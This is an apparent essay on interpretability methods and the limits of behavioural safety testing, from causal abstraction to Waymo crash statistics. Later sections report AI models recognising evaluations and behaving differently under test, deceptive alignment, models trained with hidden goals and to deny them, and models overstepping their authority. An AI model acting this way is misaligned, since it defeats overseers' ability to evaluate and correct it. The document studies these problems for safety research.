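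Suppose a network always adds three digits, x, y and z, correctly. One researcher thinks that a certain group of neurons holds x + y and that the network adds z later. Another thinks that the same neurons hold y + z and that the network adds x later. Both algorithms give the correct sum for every input, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them. The researchers can instead run the network on a source input, 4, 5, 9, and copy those neurons' activations into a run on a base input, 1, 2, 3. If the neurons hold x + y, the copied value is 4 + 5 = 9, and the network adds the base's 3 to get 12. If they hold y + z, the copied value is 5 + 9 = 14, and the network adds the base's 1 to get 15.

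Repeating this for many pairs of inputs gives the interchange-intervention accuracy:

accuracy = swaps where the network and the algorithm give the same answer / all swaps tried.

Interchange-intervention accuracy can be very low even when the network's ordinary accuracy is perfect. Suppose the neurons thought to hold x + y hold only x. After a swap, the network returns x′ + y + z, while the x + y algorithm predicts x′ + y′ + z, where x′ and y′ are the source input's first two digits. These agree only when the two inputs have the same second digit, which happens in one pair out of ten, so the accuracy is 10%. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example of a partial match, in which a small logical network is right on all four of its possible inputs but has an interchange-intervention accuracy of 81.25%. Testing the algorithm's two variables on 16 ordered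 pairs of inputs takes 32 swaps, and six of them give the wrong answer.

Watson complains that most popular explanation methods don't estimate how often they are wrong, so nobody can test them severely. This measure at least provides an error rate. But an accuracy of 90% could mean that an algorithm describes the network perfectly on nine-tenths of inputs and fails completely on the rest. Anyone using the explanation needs to know which inputs it fails on.

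A variable may also be spread across neurons. One neuron might hold s + z and another s − z, where s = x + y. Neither holds s by itself, but half of their total is s. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) deals with such cases by rewriting the activations in new coordinates before making the swap. If φ is the alignment map that does the rewriting, the procedure is

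new activations = φ⁻¹(swap part of φ(base) for the same part of φ(source)).

Researchers usually require φ to be linear, meaning each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old activations. They can then search for a good φ automatically. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) brings these techniques into a general theory that covers both exact and approximate matches.

### Smaller circuits in sparse networks

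Researchers can also find the circuit responsible for a behaviour and check whether it works without the rest of the network. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues described the best-known circuit in a language model, which identifies indirect objects. GPT-2 small uses it to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Gao compared this circuit with a newer one from a different model.

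Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) provide a more controlled comparison in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had only a few input and output connections, which made the model less likely to spread a concept across many neurons. They compared a sparse model with an ordinary dense one that predicted the training data about equally well. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average across 20 simple tasks.

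In one task, the model has to close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron responds to either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

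To find each circuit, a search algorithm looked for the smallest set of nodes that could do the task with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 86% for the right answer. The test mean-ablates every other node, which means fixing it at its average value over the training data. The node then carries no information about the current input, but its value is more typical than zero might be. The researchers also ablated the circuit and left the rest of the network intact, and performance became much worse. On these tasks, then, the circuits are close to sufficient for the behaviour and also necessary for it.

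Gao and colleagues tested another explanation by using it to predict mistakes. Their model had to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list was inside another list. They found that an attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and that a later head checks whether this average is above the threshold for two closing brackets. This method should fail on long lists, because the extra tokens lower the average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly uses two closing brackets. In 20 tokens they give an average of only 0.1, so the model wrongly uses one.

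The full model did make this mistake on long lists, and similarly capable dense models were also vulnerable. The researchers also caused the opposite error in the sparse model by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. Both results support the explanation better than more ordinary test cases would have, because nobody would expect a model that simply counted brackets to make these errors.

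The technique is hard to apply to the models people use. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and their developers do not expect them to match the most capable models. To partly solve this, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with translation layers between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect, and they call both results preliminary. They also acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

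Later work supports the idea that sparsity makes models easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the remaining weights in sparse models can be interpreted individually, which is not true of dense models. But the same weight can contribute differently to several circuits, so its role in one circuit may not fully describe what it does.

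### What causal scrubbing would require

Mean ablation is a fairly lenient test. Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed a stricter one, causal scrubbing, in 2022. If two values of a node mean the same thing under the explanation being tested, researchers should be able to exchange them without affecting performance. If a node is irrelevant under that explanation, they should also be able to replace its value with any value it took on the training data.

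The second requirement is stricter than the test by mean ablation. Suppose a node outside the circuit has the value +1 on half of all texts and −1 on the other half. Mean ablation would always set it to its average, 0. Causal scrubbing would sometimes set it to +1 and sometimes to −1, and if this changes the model's answer, the node is relevant.

The first requirement tests the names that people give to nodes. If a neuron supposedly indicates a double quotation mark, its value in one double-quoted text should work just as well in another. It won't if the strength of the signal also carries information. In the bracket circuit, for example, one node's signal has different strengths outside a list, inside one list and inside two. An explanation has to account for those strengths as well as for when the node is active.

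Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by these standards. Some meet the first requirement, but many do not, and in early results even the second requirement alone was much harder to meet than mean ablation. They argue that mean ablation is still unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because feeding a network unusual values should harm its performance far more often than help it. This argument is reasonable, but it only covers what usually happens, so it would not support a guarantee.

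They also point out a weakness in tests that patch activations between pairs of similar prompts. In one of their tasks, the model must remember whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text. Both prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so patching between them never changes the name. A circuit could therefore pass the test without the part that tracks the name, even though the model needs that part to do the task. Barez and colleagues describe standards in the field as still evolving and have proposed a common framework for evaluating claims about mechanisms.

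### Components that compensate for each other

Self-repair in networks, which McGrath and colleagues named the hydra effect in a 2023 paper, can also mislead researchers. Suppose component A normally contributes 1 to an output and component B contributes nothing. When researchers switch A off, B starts contributing 0.8. The output falls by only 0.2, so A seems unimportant even though it normally makes the entire contribution. If the researchers hold B at its normal value while they switch A off, the output falls by the full 1.

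Both measurements are correct. Someone planning to remove A needs to know that the output will fall by 0.2, while someone asking what normally produces the behaviour needs the larger figure. Researchers who report either number should therefore state what they held fixed.

Backup components are hard to find because researchers may have to switch off several components together. A network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs to test and more than 166 million groups of three. Researchers can narrow the search by looking for components whose activity changes after an ablation. Sparse circuits may also make the problem easier. Ablating the small circuits that Gao and colleagues found seriously damaged performance, so the rest of the network had no adequate backup for them.

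Even there, the researchers found some redundancy. In the bracket circuit, the model writes the same signal in two successive layers, apparently to strengthen it. They simplified their account by removing the later copy and increasing the earlier one to compensate, though they warn that careless adjustments of this kind can hide overlapping computations. The account also covers only one task, so it doesn't show what else the same components do. The six channels in the main circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers needed examples of the task to work out which ones mattered for brackets.

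### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Self-repair makes it hard to find every part of an explanation. Several complete explanations can also pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by training a network to compute XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit.

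Researchers found 85 circuits in a small network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. They found an average of 535.8 consistent ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical operations such as AND and OR. When they started from algorithms instead, they tested only two of the many that compute XOR. Both matched the network perfectly under interchange interventions, in a combined total of 159 different places. Overall, the network had more than 45,000 explanations that met the usual standards, and most were incompatible with one another.

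Part of the reason is that the network has so few inputs. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. A researcher who wants a yes-or-no reading must choose a threshold. The neuron is an OR gate if the threshold is between 0.1 and 0.5, and an AND gate if it is between 0.5 and 0.9. These readings disagree because each reduces three cases to two. Describing the neuron as counting the 1s would account for both. A more detailed description could therefore eliminate some of the rival explanations, but probably not those that place the computation in different neurons.

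Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of readings that the researchers found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training on more tasks reduced the number, but going beyond four tasks did not reduce it significantly further. Language models learn far more tasks, which could constrain them more tightly, but they are also far larger. Méloux and colleagues could not count explanations in a network of that size. They trained a network larger than the earlier ones to distinguish handwritten 0s and 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

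Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments. Adding requirements may work better. The XOR circuits passed if they worked after the researchers deleted the rest of the network. Researchers should also have to show that the parts an explanation leaves out make no difference to the intact network. This would reject a circuit that works in isolation but has little influence during normal operation.

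Some of the variety in explanations might remain because it reflects how the network works. If a network computes XOR twice in separate places, each of the two circuits will work perfectly alone. A complete explanation includes both, and a researcher who reports only one has overlooked a backup.

### When the mapping does the computing

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a different problem with causal abstraction. They proved that if the alignment map φ can be any reversible function, it can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. Passing the test then gives no information about the network, because every explanation passes.

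The proof assumes that different inputs produce different activations in the layer under study, and that later layers can produce any output if they receive the right activations. The first assumption lets a complicated enough map recover the input from the activations. The map can then calculate the algorithm's variable itself, which is the computation the researchers meant to find in the network, and store the answer in the new coordinates. The second assumption lets the reverse map turn the swapped coordinates into activations that produce the output the algorithm predicts.

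This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues applied flexible maps to untrained language models with random weights and obtained an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100% for an algorithm that identifies indirect objects. The algorithm also fitted the smallest trained models in the series, which could not do the task. As training progressed, however, a simpler map was enough for a perfect match. The map's complexity therefore seems to provide some of the information missing from the accuracy score, because the network does more of the computation when the map is simpler.

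Restricting the maps to linear functions prevents an algorithm from matching every network in this way. But there is evidence that networks represent some concepts non-linearly. The dilemma in the title is that linear maps would miss these concepts, while researchers who allow more complicated maps have no principled rule for how much complexity to accept in return for greater accuracy.

Linear maps do not guarantee a unique answer either. Suppose three neurons hold x, y and z, and a final step adds all three at once. Nothing in this network computes x + y, but a researcher can still use x + y and x − y as new coordinates for the first two neurons. With the same base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 9) as before, replacing the base's x + y with the source's gives a sum of 9 and leaves the difference at −1. Translated back, x is 4 and y is 5, so the network returns 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as the x + y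 algorithm predicts. Doing the same with y and z gives 15, as the rival algorithm predicts. Both algorithms pass the test perfectly, even though each adds two of the numbers first and the network adds all three at once.

Something similar may have happened in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), which tests several algorithms on a version of GPT-2 small trained to add three numbers. In the first four layers, algorithms that keep the numbers separate scored highly, which suggested that the model had not yet added them. But an algorithm that computes the total in one step scored perfectly in every layer, probably because it predicts only that the model will give the source's answer after a swap. Any part of the network that carries enough information to determine the total can pass that test, even if the model has not yet added the numbers. A perfect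 score is more informative when the algorithm makes a prediction that competing algorithms would get wrong.

Sparse circuits partly avoid the problem. Their nodes are individual neurons and channels and their connections are actual weights, so there is no flexible map that could do the computation. People still have to decide what each node means, but they can test their interpretations on new text.

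### Living with more than one explanation

Joshi and colleagues suggest that researchers should say which explanations their evidence cannot tell apart, and claim only what those explanations have in common. They compare the problem to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. Similarly, if all the positive reviews in a dataset are about films and all the negative ones are about restaurants, no analysis of that dataset can separate what a model represents about sentiment from what it represents about topic, though more varied data could.

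The remaining uncertainty matters more for some tasks than for others. An engineer who wants to steer a model towards politeness may only need to find a group of coordinates that contains the relevant concepts, even if nobody can separate those concepts. But to edit a single fact without disturbing others, the engineer needs to identify individual coordinates.

Several explanations can also be correct because they describe a network at different levels. One person might say that the bracket model counts nested lists, another that it averages a signal over the preceding text, and a third might list the weights. An account of how training produced these weights would answer a different question. Woodward's conditions don't require an outcome to have only one explanation, but people have to check how far each description applies. "Counts" and "averages" lead to the same predictions on short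 lists, while only "averages" predicts the mistakes on long ones. "Counts" is simpler but useful within a narrower range, which is a reason to state the range along with the explanation.

Incompatible explanations at the same level are more troubling, but scientists sometimes accept them. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe different quantities but make identical predictions. An engineer can use whichever is more convenient. Méloux and colleagues also describe a dispute in which Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention might activate a dormant pathway, and so misrepresent how a network normally works. Wu and colleagues replied, in part, that their explanation still let people predict and control the network. That reply is a good defence of a method for controlling a model, but a weaker defence of a claim about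 how the model normally works.

Rival explanations of a network may make the same predictions for every intervention tried so far, but different predictions for one nobody has tried. For example, if two explanations place a computation in different neurons, their predictions differ for what happens when one set is disabled. Looking inside a network gives researchers many more tests to choose from but, as with CoinRun, they still have to find one for which the predictions differ.

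When rival explanations of a network pass the same tests, the hope of finding a single correct explanation weakens more than the hope of finding useful ones. An engineer who wants to repair a fault can use any explanation that correctly predicts the effects of the repair. Rival explanations are a bigger problem for someone who wants to show that a model has no deceptive mechanism, because one explanation may include such a mechanism while another that passes the same tests does not.

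## What behavioural testing can and cannot establish

If rival explanations leave people unsure whether a model has a dangerous mechanism, they could instead test the model many times. A perfect record does not prove that the model never fails, but probability theory gives an upper limit on how often it is likely to fail.

### How much a clean record shows

Suppose a policy fails with probability p each time, and each trial is independent of the others. The probability that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find a limit with 95% confidence, testers look for the failure rate at which so good a record would occur only 5% of the time:

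(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 tests without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the limit at about three divided by the number of tests. If people then use the policy a million times, a rate just under 0.3% would still produce nearly 3,000 failures. To bring the limit down to one in a million, testers would need about three million tests without a failure.

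The true failure rate may be far below the limit, or even zero. But a policy that sometimes fails can also pass every test by luck. One that fails on average once in 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests, and would fail about 100 times in a million uses.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death (3 divided by the human rate). A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra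 and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

The blog Driverless Future puts the first figure at 291 million miles because it counts fatal crashes instead of deaths. Counting crashes is better here, since one crash can kill several people and their deaths are not independent.

A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety specialists, makes the deeper criticism that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its miles without an accident, when nobody would develop one without taking many precautions first. The contributor and colleagues therefore calculate how much test driving adds to the confidence people already have. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that a car has a fault that causes a failure once in 1,000 trips, and a 90% chance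 that it has none. After 3,000 clean trips, the chance of a fault falls to about 0.5%. If they had initially put the chance of a fault at 50%, it would still be nearly 5%. Their initial confidence might come from experience with similar cars or from a good causal explanation of how the software works, so an explanation can reduce how much testing they need.

All these calculations assume that trials are independent, that conditions in use match test conditions, and that the system does not behave differently because someone is testing it. The same contributor still finds it useful to calculate what the evidence would show if nothing ever changed. A safety claim that needs more evidence than people have, even under that assumption, is certainly too optimistic.

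### The record of a driverless fleet

The assumptions are closest to true when the evidence comes from normal use, because the test conditions are then the conditions of use. Waymo's robotaxis, which rely heavily on learned networks, have the best record of this kind. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around five American cities. Compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death (about three, compared with an expected 58).

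These are Waymo's own figures, but it publishes the underlying data, and its methods come from peer-reviewed papers by its staff. The latest paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo weights the human crash rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also increases the human rate for injury crashes, because about 32% of them go unreported to the police. Without that increase, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

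*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an outside study released as a preprint by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reached a similar result using crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contact, while people often fail to report real crashes. The researchers therefore read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, counting doubtful cases as crashes. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. The rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

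Waymo drove more than half of those miles in Phoenix, while the human total covers a different mix of cities. Weighting the human rate in each city by Waymo's miles there still gives a reduction of about 67%, so the mix explains almost none of the difference. But the reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo had two crashes, its rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers.

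The human comparison group includes drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues point out that a system can do better than this group without being safe. They excluded freeways but could not adjust for the speed or difficulty of the remaining roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes.

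Robotaxis also often travel empty, so fewer people are at risk of injury. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint covering several companies, compared how often crashes above a severity threshold injured someone. Injuries occurred in 28.1% of these crashes for driverless cars and 65.6% for human drivers. When the driverless cars had passengers, the figure was 43.8%, which reduces the gap from 37.5 to 21.8 percentage points. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. They probably don't account for most of Waymo's lower crash rate, however, because its cars' airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle also fell by 82%.

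The type of crash provides further evidence about how a car drives. Human drivers hit the car in front about as often as they are hit from behind. In Jang's more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the car in front only about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. That ratio could be low because driverless cars brake abruptly and cause people to run into them. But Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often per mile than human drivers, although their data are also compatible with no difference. Researchers can therefore use behavioural evidence to weigh rival explanations, even if they know nothing about the network.

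The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million Waymo miles they studied. Human drivers in the same cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, a rate that would give Waymo about 1.1 fatal crashes. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would therefore have had none about a third of the time by chance. Even with 271.3 million miles, Waymo says it has not driven enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths.

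For common crashes, Waymo's crash record gives strong grounds for trust without a mechanistic explanation, which is about as good a case as computational reliabilists could ask for. But most of the evidence arrived only after the cars were on the road. To decide whether new software is safe enough to release, Waymo uses simulations, other tests and a structured argument that the remaining risk is reasonable. It says it does not base this decision on the crash record. Nobody can calculate a comparable crash rate for Waymo's competitors, because they do not publish enough information about their mileage.

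### One fault in every car

Cars running the same software can all make the same mistake, whereas human drivers have different habits. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, the software could slow down for standing water on faster roads without stopping. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, and regulators estimated that all of them had the defect.

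No amount of driving in dry weather could have revealed this fault or shown how many cars might fail at once in a heavy storm. An average crash rate mostly reflects common conditions, so it can be accurate and still reveal very little about rare ones.

Waymo's figures also combine many versions of its software, because dividing the miles between versions would leave too few for reliable comparisons. The latest version may well be better than the average, but earlier versions drove most of the miles. If an update changes how the cars handle junctions, engineers need some reason to think earlier results at junctions still apply.

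The same problem arises when people test language models. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, made up of 100 rewordings of each of ten requests. If the model treats all the rewordings of a request alike, the testers have only ten independent trials. The exact limit is then 26% instead of 0.3%. The approximation 3/n gives 30%, which is slightly too high because there are so few trials.

Repairs can be hard to assess for a similar reason. Waymo's cars had driven past stopped school buses that had their lights flashing, and in November 2025 the company finished installing an update meant to fix this across its fleet. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the US road safety regulator later opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it knew about had happened afterwards. The regulator is also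 trying to establish the cause. The inquiry does not show that the repair failed, but a fix that works in the cases engineers tested may not work in others if nobody has identified why the cars fail to stop.

### Weak opponents and a strong Go program

Ordinary tests may also miss situations that rarely arise unless someone looks for them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to defeat KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat it. It won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing them all. KataGo usually failed to detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring.

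The attack also worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. KataGo's results against strong players were a good measure of its performance against them, but didn't reveal its weakness to this tactic, because strong players had no reason to try it.

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: a version of KataGo trained on positions designed to teach it about the attack, another version that they repeatedly trained against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some defences worked against known attacks, but newly trained attackers defeated all three. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring-building tactic.

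Behavioural testing revealed the original weakness. Wang and colleagues let their attacker query KataGo's network to predict its moves, but did not need to explain how the network chose them. A search for failures can therefore be much more informative than another million normal games. However, an unsuccessful search is hard to interpret. The rule of three applies to a random sample of the situations a policy will meet, while an attacker deliberately looks for unusual ones. If the attacker finds no weakness, testers have learned only that this search failed with the time and computing power available, and they cannot quantify the chance that a better search would succeed.

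Go programs are also easy to test because the rules are fixed, a game takes few resources to play, and the winner is clear. Someone testing a language model has to consider far more situations and may have trouble deciding whether an answer was harmful. If repeated attacks and repairs did not make Go programs secure, the same cycle is unlikely to be enough for a general-purpose model.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

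Testers can sometimes estimate how likely a failure is before they see one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that it will produce an unwanted behaviour. A prompt with a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer will almost certainly look safe if tried once. But researchers can calculate the probability of a specific answer without waiting for it to appear, by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word. If many different answers could show the behaviour, they can estimate its probability by asking the same question repeatedly.

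They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of prompts grows in a regular way as the set gets larger. If p is the highest probability among n prompts, the relationship is roughly

−ln(−ln p) = a + b × ln n,

where a and b are constants that researchers estimate from the test results. In other words, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same fraction.

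Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst of 100 prompts has a 10⁻⁸ probability of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁶. The tenfold increase in prompts has multiplied the exponent by 0.75. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of 10⁻⁴·⁵, and the worst of a million will have a probability of about one in 340. An ordinary test that ran each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly find no failures, so it would not reveal this trend.

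Jones and colleagues report that such forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The behaviours they forecast included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and choosing actions that would give the model more power. Forecasting improves on counting failures and does not require an explanation of the model.

The forecast depends on the deployment prompts coming from the same source as the test prompts, and on the pattern continuing beyond the tested range. Testers must also know which behaviour to look for. If a model misbehaves only in response to a phrase that appears in none of the test prompts, the test probabilities may not reveal the problem. The method can therefore help with failures caused by rare combinations of familiar conditions, but much less with failures that depend on something new.

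### When a model recognises the test

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran it through existing tests for misaligned behaviour, which place a model in invented situations where it could do something harmful or dishonest. The measured rate of misalignment had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it could pass them by choosing the most ethical action. The result therefore did not show how the model would behave when it did not think it was being tested.

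Jack Lindsey's team found a pattern in the model's activations that represented being in an evaluation. When they subtracted this pattern during the tests, the model became less likely to treat the situations as artificial, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Because the prompts had not changed, this was evidence that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test.

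A simple calculation shows why running more tests of the same kind would not have solved the problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in 8% of the cases in which it does not suspect a test, and never in the cases in which it does. If it recognises 95% of the tests, its measured failure rate will be

0.95 × 0% + 0.05 × 8% = 0.4%.

A million more tests would make the 0.4% estimate more precise. If the model rarely suspects a test in real use, its failure rate there will be close to 8%.

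The 8% figure for Sonnet 4.5, though, does not estimate how often the model misbehaves with ordinary users, because the tests were designed to elicit misbehaviour and most conversations are nothing like them. Even for these situations, the figure might be too low, because subtracting the pattern only partly removed the model's awareness, or too high, because interfering with a network can disrupt other things it does. Researchers can check for such disruption by subtracting unrelated patterns of similar strength and seeing whether the model misbehaves as often.

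The result also does not show that the model had a plan to deceive anyone. A model might recognise that a story about corporate fraud is artificial and respond as the story seems to require, much as a person might in a role-play. Whatever the motive, behaviour in the test is then weaker evidence about behaviour outside it. Safety researchers worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing so that it can pursue other aims later. Barez and colleagues say that standard behavioural safety measures, including attempts to provoke bad answers, are not robust to it.

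Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently under test before language models did. Their software detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust on the open road, without first examining the software. This suggests that developers could address evaluation awareness by purely behavioural means, making tests so realistic that the model cannot tell them from real use. For example, they could replay real requests, with users' permission, instead of inventing dramatic ones.

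Realistic tests should help, but it is hard to know when they are realistic enough. Testers can ask the model whether it suspects a test, or look for suspicion in its written reasoning. If neither reveals suspicion, they cannot tell whether the model failed to recognise the test or recognised it without writing so. Some situations are also too dangerous to create, such as giving a model access to a real power grid to learn whether it would misuse it. A convincing simulation may be nearly as hard to build as the grid's own control system. The intervention on Sonnet 4.5 was useful because it changed what the model seemed to believe about a test without requiring a more realistic one.

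### Faults that tests do catch

Behavioural tests are still useful even if models can recognise when they are being tested. If internal tests show that a new model sometimes goes beyond what it is authorised to do, the developer knows there is a problem and can postpone the release without first finding a mechanistic explanation.

Tests are good at finding frequent faults. If a model oversteps its authority in 5% of tasks, the probability that 100 independent tests all miss the fault is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A failure proves that the model is capable of the behaviour, even if it suspected it was being tested. A clean record is harder to interpret, because it could come from a safe model, from tests that didn't trigger the failure, or from a model that recognised the tests.

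A failure in testing is a good reason to delay a release, but it provides little evidence about how many other faults the tests missed. If developers then train the model until it passes, they will need to test it on tasks the training did not cover to check whether the repair holds more widely.

### Whether better tests could close the gap

Developers can limit the damage from faults they have missed by releasing a system gradually. By the rule of three, the limit on the failure rate after n uses without a failure is about 3/n. If developers then allow k times as many uses in the next stage, a system at that limit would fail about 3k times during that stage. Expanding tenfold after each stage without failures thus risks about 30 failures in the next, whether the expansion is from 1,000 uses to 10,000 or from a million to ten million. Doubling would risk about six.

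Discovering failures through gradual release may be acceptable when the failures are minor, especially if developers notice them quickly and stop the release. This requires good monitoring, which is still difficult even for cars. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says that the current system for collecting crash data is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars continuously. Gradual release is much less useful if a single failure could be catastrophic, because developers would learn of the danger only after the harm had occurred.

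Another option is to limit the system to uses that the evidence covers. Waymo collected most of its record on city streets and does not apply the results to freeways, where it has driven too little for a comparison. A company could similarly prevent a language model from sending money or changing important files until it had evidence about those actions. The model would not need to be reliable at actions it could not take, but people would lose whatever useful work it could have done with them.

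Developers could use random sampling, deliberate attacks, forecasts of rare failures based on the most extreme test results, and cautious release to justify trust in many systems without explaining how they work. This seems most achievable for a system like a robotaxi, which does one job, fails in ways people can see, and has no obvious way to tell an examiner from a passenger. A better explanation could still help engineers decide what to test next, but they could often work that out by other means.

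Testing cannot resolve the uncertainty in the same way when a policy's behaviour depends on a condition that testers cannot safely create or convincingly imitate. Suppose one model never misuses its access, and another would do so only if it were sure that the opportunity was real. Both will pass every test that does not present a real opportunity. As with the two goals in CoinRun, testers cannot use the results to tell the models apart. They need other evidence, such as the training that produced each model or the computations inside it.

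That evidence need not be a full explanation. Lindsey's team found one pattern, changed it, and reran the old tests. They still had to judge the model by its behaviour, but knowing something about its internals let them run a test they had not got from prompts alone.

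## Whether explanations have improved prediction, detection and repair

Lindsey's team benefited from examining the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but a single case is weak evidence of how often this helps. Barez and colleagues write that many interpretability studies rely on the largely untested assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms leads directly to a safer system. In their survey, they therefore consider whether people could do the same safety tasks just as well without interpretability.

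A fair test would give two groups the same task, time and computing power, and let only one look inside the model. Even if that group did better, an explanation might not be the reason, since a probe can flag misuse while explaining very little. Researchers would therefore also have to compare people who have an explanation with people who have the same access but no explanation.

### Finding what a model hides

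In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an early test of detection in which four teams looked for a model's hidden goal. Three of them discovered it, which was to exploit flaws in the model's reward system. Nanda's team pointed out that the training data also contained clues, so it is hard to credit this result to interpretability. In an online discussion, Marks later said that searching the data by meaning had proved a good alternative to using a sparse autoencoder. He took this as a sign that people need interpretability less often than he had thought.

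Four teams are also too few to compare methods, and no team can repeat the audit once it knows the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent that could run more than 11,000 audits. Its 56 test models were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another invented citations about AI safety.

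Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and the rest from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which a model with their name had behaved that way. The researchers then trained every model not to confess. Some were trained only to imitate unrevealing answers, while others received stricter training that also penalised confessions.

The investigating agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could write up to 25,000 tokens while investigating, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. Using only ordinary chat, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

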